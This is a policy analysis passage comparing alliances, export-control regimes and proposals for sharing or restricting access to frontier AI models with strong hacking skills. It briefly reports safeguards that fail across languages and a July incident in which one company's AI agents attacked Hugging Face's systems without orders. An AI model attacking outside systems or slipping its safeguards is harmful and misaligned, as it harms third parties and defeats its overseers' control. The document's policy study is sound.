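So far the partnership has given general advice. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* reports that the five countries issued a three-page statement on 22 June, saying they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. Most of the statement repeated standard advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need a connection. The countries also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner. They named no company or model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*.

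Membership in the partnership did not protect countries from the American export order, which still applied to the other four on 22 June. The partnership had no procedure for exempting its members, and it could not make anyone follow the advice. CNA reports that CISA, which co-signed the statement, had recently used its domestic powers to give American officials three days to deal with serious flaws in government networks. The other partners could set the same deadline only through their own national rules.

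A stronger role would not require a new treaty. The NSA, whose director decides which models the US review covers, could tell its British counterpart, GCHQ, when a model had crossed the classified threshold and why. The four partners would then know whether a restriction was a response to a real danger, which they could not tell from abroad in June.

These agencies also break into foreign networks, and unpatched flaws help them do it, so a country outside the partnership might suspect them of keeping the best flaws for themselves. Giving the Five Eyes priority access, as Lori Trahan proposed in November, would also leave out Japan, Germany and South Korea, whose companies make equipment that hospitals and power stations around the world depend on.

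The five countries can publish jointly with other countries when the material is not secret. In November 2023 the British and American cyber agencies, with agencies from 16 other countries including Chile and Nigeria, issued guidelines for secure AI development. They could issue a warning about a new model the same way, and a bank in Lagos might take it more seriously if Nigeria's own agency had signed it.

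### NATO and the Ankara summit

NATO members share networks and follow common rules for classified information, so a weakness in one ally's systems can expose the others' secrets. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the AI model Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted its export controls. Before the meeting, Stanciuc wrote, citing a Politico report, that access to such models would come up in informal talks, though the official programme barely mentioned it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. Estonia was not among the 15 countries that the press had named as home to Glasswing partners. That list included only nine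 of the 31 allies other than the United States.

An agreement on access through NATO would need the consent of all 32 members. As a rough illustration, suppose that each member of a group has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* members objects is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for seven members, 52% for NATO's 32 and 43% for the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Real governments influence each other, and a shared emergency can bring them together quickly, as when NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause within a day of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But on a question like access to a commercial model, one ally with a grievance could hold up the others.

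NATO is better placed to protect its own networks than to allocate access among its members. It reportedly joined Glasswing in June under its own name. If its technical staff can use a restricted model on the alliance's shared systems, all 32 members benefit from the repairs, including those with no Glasswing partner at home. National systems would still need separate help. Anthropic also said in its October guidance that it would be extra cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military customers.

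### Joint tests by national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI, including AISI and CAISI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Members have run several joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries get comparable results. In the first, in November 2024, they tested the academic knowledge of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, its skill in several languages, and how often it made up facts that were not in a text it had been given.

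Singapore led the next exercise, in which institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders both varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI graders sometimes disagreed with human graders. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore comply in another language, and an AI grader may miss it.

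The third exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes used public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. They focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores, because small choices in the set-up can change what an agent manages to do. The published list of participants did not include the United States.

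None of these exercises gave the members a restricted model to test, but they do help an institute without access judge someone else's results. Suppose Japan's institute and AISI run the same cyber test on GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, and get nearly the same score. Japan's institute then has good reason to trust AISI's score for Mythos 5, which it cannot check itself. If the two scores differ widely, it should ask AISI how the test was set up before it warns any hospitals.

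The network cannot make a developer or a government share a model. Britain coordinates the network but still missed the early test of Mythos 5.1. Members also have no common system for handling secret findings, so a detailed report on a new attack method would have to pass directly between two governments that trust each other. The network is already good at publishing shared test methods, which outsiders can use without joining.

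### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica differs from the other allied groups because the United States depends on its partners: building an AI data centre takes chips, chipmaking machines, minerals and energy from many countries. The State Department held the first summit in December 2025. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing the founding declaration, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, but both have since joined. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists ten members that joined in 2026, including the Netherlands, the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan.

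Joining Pax Silica did not bring access to models. The EU and several European governments signed up in late June while the export order still shut them out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that they could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and build alternatives where they could not. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Canada's and the EU's plans for their own AI industries are consistent with it.

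On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" and explains in a footnote that some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence.

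The text uses the word "access" twice. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and want to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not mention AI models, their testing or their release, so a bank in Singapore or Tokyo could not cite it to request access to Mythos 5.

The weights of a restricted model such as Mythos 5 might still count as a sensitive technology under the declaration. Its definition includes software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage if stolen or transferred to them. If the weights qualify, the signatories would share a reason to prevent their theft but would still have no right to use the model.

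The declaration also creates no licensing duty, deadline or penalty. Newspapers reported a plan for a joint list of critical technologies (Mint attributes the report to the Financial Times), but the published text contains no list and no promise to write one. It does promise working groups. The State Department proposed five, and the one on "security and resilience" is the most likely place to discuss models. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, or by about mid-May 2027. Sharaf also discussed protecting AI models from end to end with the president of the security company CrowdStrike.

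Pax Silica's membership is also an imperfect fit for coordinating access. Five of the nine partners that signed in November were on the reported list of countries with Glasswing members, but Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not. Canada and New Zealand were on that list but did not sign. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, but there is no public evidence that they have.

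VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to the approach, saying that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. When Pax Silica began, the State Department had said that it was not meant to isolate any country.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement's rule on hacking tools

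Governments have coordinated control of dangerous technology for decades through export-control regimes. The members agree on a list of sensitive items, and each government requires licences to export them under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members and changes its lists only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. China is not a member and has no duty to follow the lists.

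The arrangement has already tried to control hacking tools. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or change how other software runs. The controls covered software specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

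Security researchers objected to the second part because they often have to explain how an attacker would exploit a flaw to convince a company that it is real, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. A researcher in Ottawa might have needed an export licence to warn a software maker in Tokyo. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, companies and researchers submitted hundreds of mostly critical comments, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

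The members narrowed the controls in December 2017. They exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and they replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control". It took them four years to fix a definition that hindered defenders, and the United States did not issue its own version of the rule until 2021. In 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills. At that pace, a mistake that took as long to fix would last through several generations of models.

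The narrowed rule probably doesn't cover Mythos 5 anyway. It applies to software "specially designed or modified" for work with intrusion software, and Anthropic says Mythos's hacking skill came with general progress in coding. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security research, would come closer to the definition. The general model could be as dangerous as the specialised one, so a control list based on the developer's intent would miss much of the risk.

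Russia's veto has led other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to act outside it. In 2023 and 2024, Britain, France, Japan and several others adopted very similar national controls on quantum computers, and in September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. An allied group could do the same for AI models without Russia's consent. Its controls would cover only its own members' developers. This limit matters more for AI than for quantum computers because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models.

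### The Australia Group's rule on refusals

The Australia Group began in 1985, after investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought some of the ingredients and equipment through ordinary trade. The group now lists chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and its guidelines also cover knowledge sent electronically. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, it works by consensus and is not based on a treaty, but its members share a clearer aim and do not include Russia.

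Its most useful rule for AI is that a member that refuses a licence tells the other members, who are expected to consult it before they approve essentially the same sale. Otherwise, a buyer whom Germany refused could simply try Japan.

The same rule could work for a model on a developer's server. Suppose Anthropic turns down a company that looks like a front for a hostile intelligence service. The company can apply to OpenAI the next day. If the two developers, or their governments, told each other about serious refusals, OpenAI would know to ask what Anthropic had found. Sharing refusals would also spread mistakes. A power company that Anthropic wrongly suspected could lose every supplier at once, so a shared list would need an appeals process, which Anthropic's current terms do not offer.

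Other parts of the regimes fit a hosted model less well. A list describes an item by its technical properties, but what a customer can do with a hosted model depends on the account's filters and permissions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a purely technical list would treat them alike. Both regimes also exempt what is already in the public domain, so an ordinary list would no longer cover a model once its developer had published the weights.

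A hosted model is easier to supervise than most controlled goods. A government that approves the sale of a chemical reactor can rarely watch what the buyer makes, whereas the developer of a hosted model can log each request and close an account within minutes. An allied agreement could therefore rely less on getting the initial approval right and more on common rules for monitoring use and withdrawing access, provided that customers accept the monitoring. Governments will find monitoring hardest to accept when the model is searching their own secret systems.

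### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

All the countries that lack access to restricted models can take part in the UN's work on AI, whereas the export-control regimes and allied groups leave most of them out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. Governments, companies and others discuss AI policy in the dialogue, and the General Assembly scheduled meetings for it in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses.

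The panel could help governments that have no testing institute, for example by explaining what AISI's results for Mythos 5 imply for a hospital with old computers. A health minister in Ghana might trust the panel's explanation more than one from Anthropic or the NSA. But the panel has no right to test models and must rely on what others publish or agree to share. An annual report would also come too late to warn governments about a model like GLM-5.3.

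The lack of American support is the bigger problem. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. By contrast, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. China gives up little by taking that position while American companies control the most restricted models, but the position also appeals to the many countries that no allied group has invited.

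An international warning needs someone in the receiving country to act on it. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report found especially clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises. The UN could help without access to any model by training a contact point in each country and testing whether it answers at night.

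### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China host most of the developers whose choices determine how long a head start lasts. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep models with dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so keeping these models from them is one of the few aims the two governments plainly share.

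China and the United States held their first exchange on AI in September as part of trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's later state visit to Washington, the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same month.

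Neither the United States nor China offered the other access to its models. Trump said after the summit that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Yeni Şafak lists the topics Bessent mentioned as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which are closer to incident response than to sharing access.

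In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA, citing Reuters, gives a similar account. If American and Chinese testers used comparable methods, a Chinese developer could find out before publishing the weights whether its model had reached the level that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, though it would still need a reason to wait. The exchange could also help developers make models better at hacking, because a detailed test of that skill shows them what to train for.

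The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed the mechanism in September, and that the two countries still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can be fast, but it fails when an official is asleep, out of favour or newly appointed. A working channel would need named offices on both sides, staff on duty at all hours, and an agreed definition of a serious incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a useful test of that definition, because an American company's agents attacked another company's systems without orders from any government.

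Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when talks would begin. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the two leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers the use of AI in war and does not restrict which models either country releases.

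The leaders' meeting may have been the November exchange that both governments had promised, as The Korea Times expected in September. There is no public sign of a separate session between officials or testers. For access decisions, the most valuable safeguard would be notice before a developer publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking or biological skills. Even 30 days' notice would let defenders in every country prepare, and China could agree to it without getting access to Mythos.

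The dialogue is fragile because it is tied to trade. Beijing counts the September session as part of its trade consultations, and days before the Shenzhen meeting Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reports that the two countries' trade truce runs out in January. Trump and Xi are due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

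## Proposals for sharing access among allies

No existing body has the job of deciding which countries may use a restricted model. Politicians and researchers have proposed arrangements to fill that gap. A few would let friendly governments or companies use American models. The rest involve sharing warnings, slowing development or setting common rules, which would affect access only indirectly.

### The trusted partners idea at Evian

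The G7 summit in Evian opened on Monday 15 June, three days after the American order that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the order, about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, which carries Reuters' report, relies on three unnamed diplomatic sources and credits the Financial Times with the first report.

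One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington made Germany a trusted partner, the German government could presumably choose which hospitals and agencies used a model. If Washington chose companies individually, a German bank might get the model while Germany's cybersecurity agency did not. The press reports do not specify the criteria for choosing partners, how many there would be, or how a partner could lose its status.

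The argument for the scheme was that G7 countries could use the models to protect themselves better against rivals such as China. A White House official neither accepted nor rejected the idea, replying that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on its security concerns about Anthropic's model. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory.

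The leaders were still discussing the scheme on the last day, 17 June, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. At a lunch with AI executives, Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that she also argued the two sides had "complementary strengths", with the United States supplying frontier models and Europe a growing group of innovative companies.

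The G7's official text on AI and the economy, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), does not mention trusted partners or access to models. In its one paragraph on frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. The leaders urged all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy and fertiliser.

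None of the nine statements that G7 leaders adopted at Evian has AI in its title. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, but the quoted words do not appear in the growth statement. The commitment concerns how to assess a model, not who may use it.

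Macron (2026) went further than the statement. In *G7*, the transcript of his closing press conference, he said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where several democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. It is unclear whether they met, and no agreement on access has become public.

Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the trusted partners formula as a summit compromise under which Washington would set the conditions of use and oversight. This reading of American interests is plausible, but no government has published a draft to confirm it.

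The phrase appeared in the executive order of 2 June, before the summit. The US programme that now has that name is for companies, and The Information reports widespread confusion about it. Nobody has shown that the programme gives allied governments what their representatives asked for at Evian.

### Belfield's four institutions

Researchers were designing ways to share control of advanced AI well before the summit. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that build on one another. The paper dates from September 2024, when the Biden administration's reporting rules were still in force, so parts of it are out of date. Its approach relies mainly on controlling access to advanced chips, which every developer needs and only a few companies can make.

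The first institution is national regulation. Developers would report their largest training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect the weights and submit to independent tests. Regulators could eventually refuse permission to release a model that failed, a step Belfield calls release gate regulation.

The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would monitor and harmonise the national rules, promote research and share benefits. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of national testing institutes.

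The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the best chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This gives an excluded country an unusually clear way to join, because it would know which laws to pass and what it would get for passing them. With the chips it could run open-weight models or train its own, but it still could not make an American company serve it a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

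The fourth institution, which Belfield calls a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, is the most relevant to access. The United States, allied democracies and leading companies would jointly pay for giant computing clusters and carry out the largest training runs on them. The possible allies include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield estimates that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's might be possible by 2030. It would need as much power as a city of a million people and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which few companies could afford alone.

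One proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which places allies in three tiers according to how much they pay. A country's tier determines how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. In a similar AI partnership, allies would receive access in return for their investment rather than as a favour.

Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best rank.

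| Property | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They add up to 10 for the partnership and 16 for each of the two alternatives, which makes the partnership look far better, since lower totals are better. But the sum gives feasibility the same weight as each of the other six properties, even though a project can have those six only if it is built.

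Events since 2024 support Belfield's doubts about feasibility. President Trump revoked the American rules that the first institution was meant to build on, and companies have kept training frontier models without an allied project. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous training runs, and Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that dependence. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a partnership could spend years building a lead that soon disappears.

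The F-35 programme also shows that a paying member may not be able to rely on keeping its place. The United States removed Turkey in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had invested in the programme and made parts for the aircraft. Poorer countries might not be able to afford to join at all. Belfield compares the cost of a very large cluster to about $400 billion, and at that price even a 0.1% share would cost $400 million.

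### Early access, early warning and coordinated pauses

Some proposals need no new institution on this scale. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose one called differential access, which means shaping who can use a cyber capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers.

Under one proposal, a developer would choose among three approaches according to how dangerous a capability is. It would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, check users before giving them access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Some defenders would still get the most dangerous capabilities so that they could prepare before attackers have them. Project Glasswing closely resembles this most restrictive approach, and the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced later resemble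 the middle one. The developer would select defenders by role and skill, which helps a well-run hospital in any country, but the proposal doesn't resolve what should happen when the developer's government objects to that country having access.

Joe O'Brien, Ee and others at the same think tank had earlier proposed a way to share warnings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The proposal adapts security researchers' practice of reporting software flaws privately before publishing them. A developer, an outside tester or anyone else who finds a dangerous capability sends evidence of it to a central coordinator, who assesses the report and passes it to the defenders who can act on it.

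If a tester discovered that a new model could take over hospital networks, the coordinator could alert the health department and ask other developers whether their models can do the same. The system was designed for the US government, so the German or Kenyan government would not be alerted unless it had an arrangement with the coordinator. Such an arrangement would be easier to negotiate than access to the model, since the coordinator could send a warning without the method of attack.

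The oldest of the three ideas, coordinated pausing, comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the capability and add safety precautions.
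5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause could be voluntary and rest on public pressure, or developers could agree to it among themselves. A single auditor could test all the developers' models, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting supply.

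A shared pause addresses the weakest-link problem because a developer that stops has some assurance that its rivals will stop too, but that assurance disappears if one strong developer stays out. Voluntary pauses now look harder than they did in 2023 because Anthropic has dropped its promise to withhold an unsafe model regardless of what its rivals release. However, its chief executive's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws covering risk assessment, independent evaluators and the pace of development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

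### Proposals that reach beyond allies

Belfield thought a joint project between the United States and China was neither feasible nor desirable, and left agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his partnership. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence soon, would instead involve China from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join.

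Members of the proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Because the two governments distrust each other, inspectors would track advanced chips and check how they were being used. Today's safe applications would stay available. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The proposal restricts future development but largely leaves open who may use a dangerous model that already exists.

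Britain has a more modest plan for its G20 presidency in 2027. At the United Nations in September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, so it covers more of the excluded countries than the G7.

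Burnham wants to copy the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles and each country then applied them at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). The precedent suggests that countries can coordinate quickly. G20 leaders first met in November 2008, and by April 2009 they had agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial rules. But governments then faced undeniable losses, and Washington opposes creating a similar international body for AI.

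On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first is that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. The second is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

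Burnham's September speech also mentioned the "access" that countries need to prepare, but the four principles do not promise it. Under the compact, an excluded country would learn more about American models but would gain no right to use or test one. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so a government without its own testers could ask AISI to explain a result or help it run a test, although AISI can share only what its own agreements allow.

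The leaders are due to sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham announced it. If leading open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, they will have time to catch up with today's best closed models and some of their successors before the signing. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the summit. AISI was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's December meeting in Miami, which would let governments discuss them a year before the summit.

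Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Before the UN meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries appealed for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the appeal. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a narrower step, an international forum to test models and assess their risks. Al Majalla links this to a wider idea at Evian of Washington-led coordination among democracies, which would again leave China out.

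### Narrower changes proposed since June

Several think tanks and lawyers have proposed fixes to existing rules in response to the summer's events. Mayer Brown's suggestion, to add a temporary entry for models to the export control list, bears most directly on access. If BIS exempted named allies from the new controls, other countries could try to qualify for the exemption by adopting similar controls.

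Hurel's published standard for access and the Center for American Progress' plan for a temporary power to restrict models would make the reasons for a restriction easier to see, but neither would give an ally a right to use a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should rely on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions when deciding whether to accept AI's high-stakes outputs. Applied to access, this principle would require Washington to show allies some of the test results behind a restriction, and allies to show that their security is good enough to receive a model.

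### How the designs compare

The proposals differ most in who makes the decision. The US government would probably keep it under the Evian idea, developers make it under differential access, and an international agency would have a share in it under Belfield's chip agreement.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal or expulsion | How an excluded country qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
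| Trusted partners, Evian | Probably Washington | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Secure Chips Agreement | International agency and chip-exporting members | Audits of national regulation | Years to set up | Loss of certification ends chip imports | Adopt regulation that the agency certifies |
| Allied partnership | United States, allies and companies | Tests before deployment | Years to set up | The US removed Turkey from the F-35 programme | Pay or contribute resources, if members agree |
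| Differential access | Developer | The model's danger; the defender's role and skill | Days or weeks | On the developer's terms | Its organisations apply separately |
| Coordinated disclosure | Central coordinator | Reports from developers and testers | Days | Little to lose, since members share warnings | Arrange to receive warnings |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Failed safety tests | At once, if agreed beforehand | Work resumes at a safety threshold | No role for countries; their developers can join |
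| Superintelligence agreement | Coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking and inspections | Years to negotiate | Members act against violators | Accept the limits and inspections |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Developers' reports and independent checks | November 2027 | Not yet proposed | G20 members take part; others can seek AISI's help |
| Export-list exemption | BIS | Published technical criteria | At once, when the rule exists | Licence applications and courts | Adopt equivalent controls |

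These proposals involve a tradeoff between speed and fairness. Differential access is quick because one company decides, but that also leaves a refused applicant with nowhere else to go. The Secure Chips Agreement has the clearest conditions for joining, but the agency that would apply them does not exist. A published export exemption is reasonably quick and fair, though the government can change the rule.

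An access scheme also needs firmer protection against sudden expulsion than a warning scheme does. A member expelled from a warning scheme stops receiving new messages but keeps the ones it has, while a member that loses access to a model may have to stop repairs halfway.

### Would they have changed June or September?

The Evian scheme was a reaction to the June shutdown, but it probably would not have kept Fable 5, the public model, online. A list of trusted countries would not have solved Anthropic's problem of checking nationality, since the company would have had to tell Germans from Brazilians as well as foreigners from Americans.

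A list of trusted organisations would have worked better for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew who its users were. If Washington and its allies had already agreed on which British and Japanese organisations to include, Lutnick could have added them to his list of American organisations on 26 June or exempted them from the start. An exemption from the start could have spared partners using Mythos 5 the 14-day gap.

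Coordinated disclosure might have changed the government's decision, because a coordinator could have asked other developers to repeat the Amazon researchers' test before the government acted. If their models had found the same flaws, as Anthropic later reported, the argument for blocking only Anthropic's models would have been much weaker. If Fable had done far more damage than the others, allies would have had better reason to accept the order.

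The September dispute was about whether American testers should go first. The June executive order already puts their review ahead of release to trusted partners, so an Evian scheme built on the order would have turned the disputed request that Britain go after the Americans into a rule. The scheme would have helped AISI only if it also set a deadline for finishing the American review.

A political alliance without such terms gave Britain little protection. On 22 September, Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's headline. Two days later, Politico reported the White House request that AI developers not share models. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* called the reported reversal in October a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work, but nothing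 public suggests that it included a written right to test.

| Design | June shutdown | September dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners, Evian | Could have kept Mythos 5 available to listed organisations | Could have helped only with a deadline for the US review |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No; it covers chips | Perhaps, if the agency's testers had rights to new models |
| Allied partnership | Probably, if allies had contractual rights to the models | Probably, for models that the partnership built |
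| Differential access | No; Anthropic already practised it and the order overrode it | No; the government's request would still have applied |
| Coordinated disclosure | Perhaps, through earlier comparison of the evidence | Partly; Britain could have received findings without the model |
| Coordinated pausing | Might have extended the interruption to rival developers | Perhaps, if AISI had been the common auditor |
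| Superintelligence agreement | Would have banned the training of such models | Same answer |
| Manchester Compact | No; its principles do not cover access | Would have strengthened Britain's argument, without a right to test |
| Export-list exemption | Yes, if BIS had used it in place of a private letter | No; the dispute concerned a request, not a licence |

All these answers assume that the United States would have kept its word under pressure. An administration that feared an imminent attack could have suspended a trusted partner list as quickly as it sent the June letter. A standing scheme would have made the suspension more visible and given allies a promise to cite, so suspending the list would have been politically harder but still possible.

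### Objections to a standing scheme

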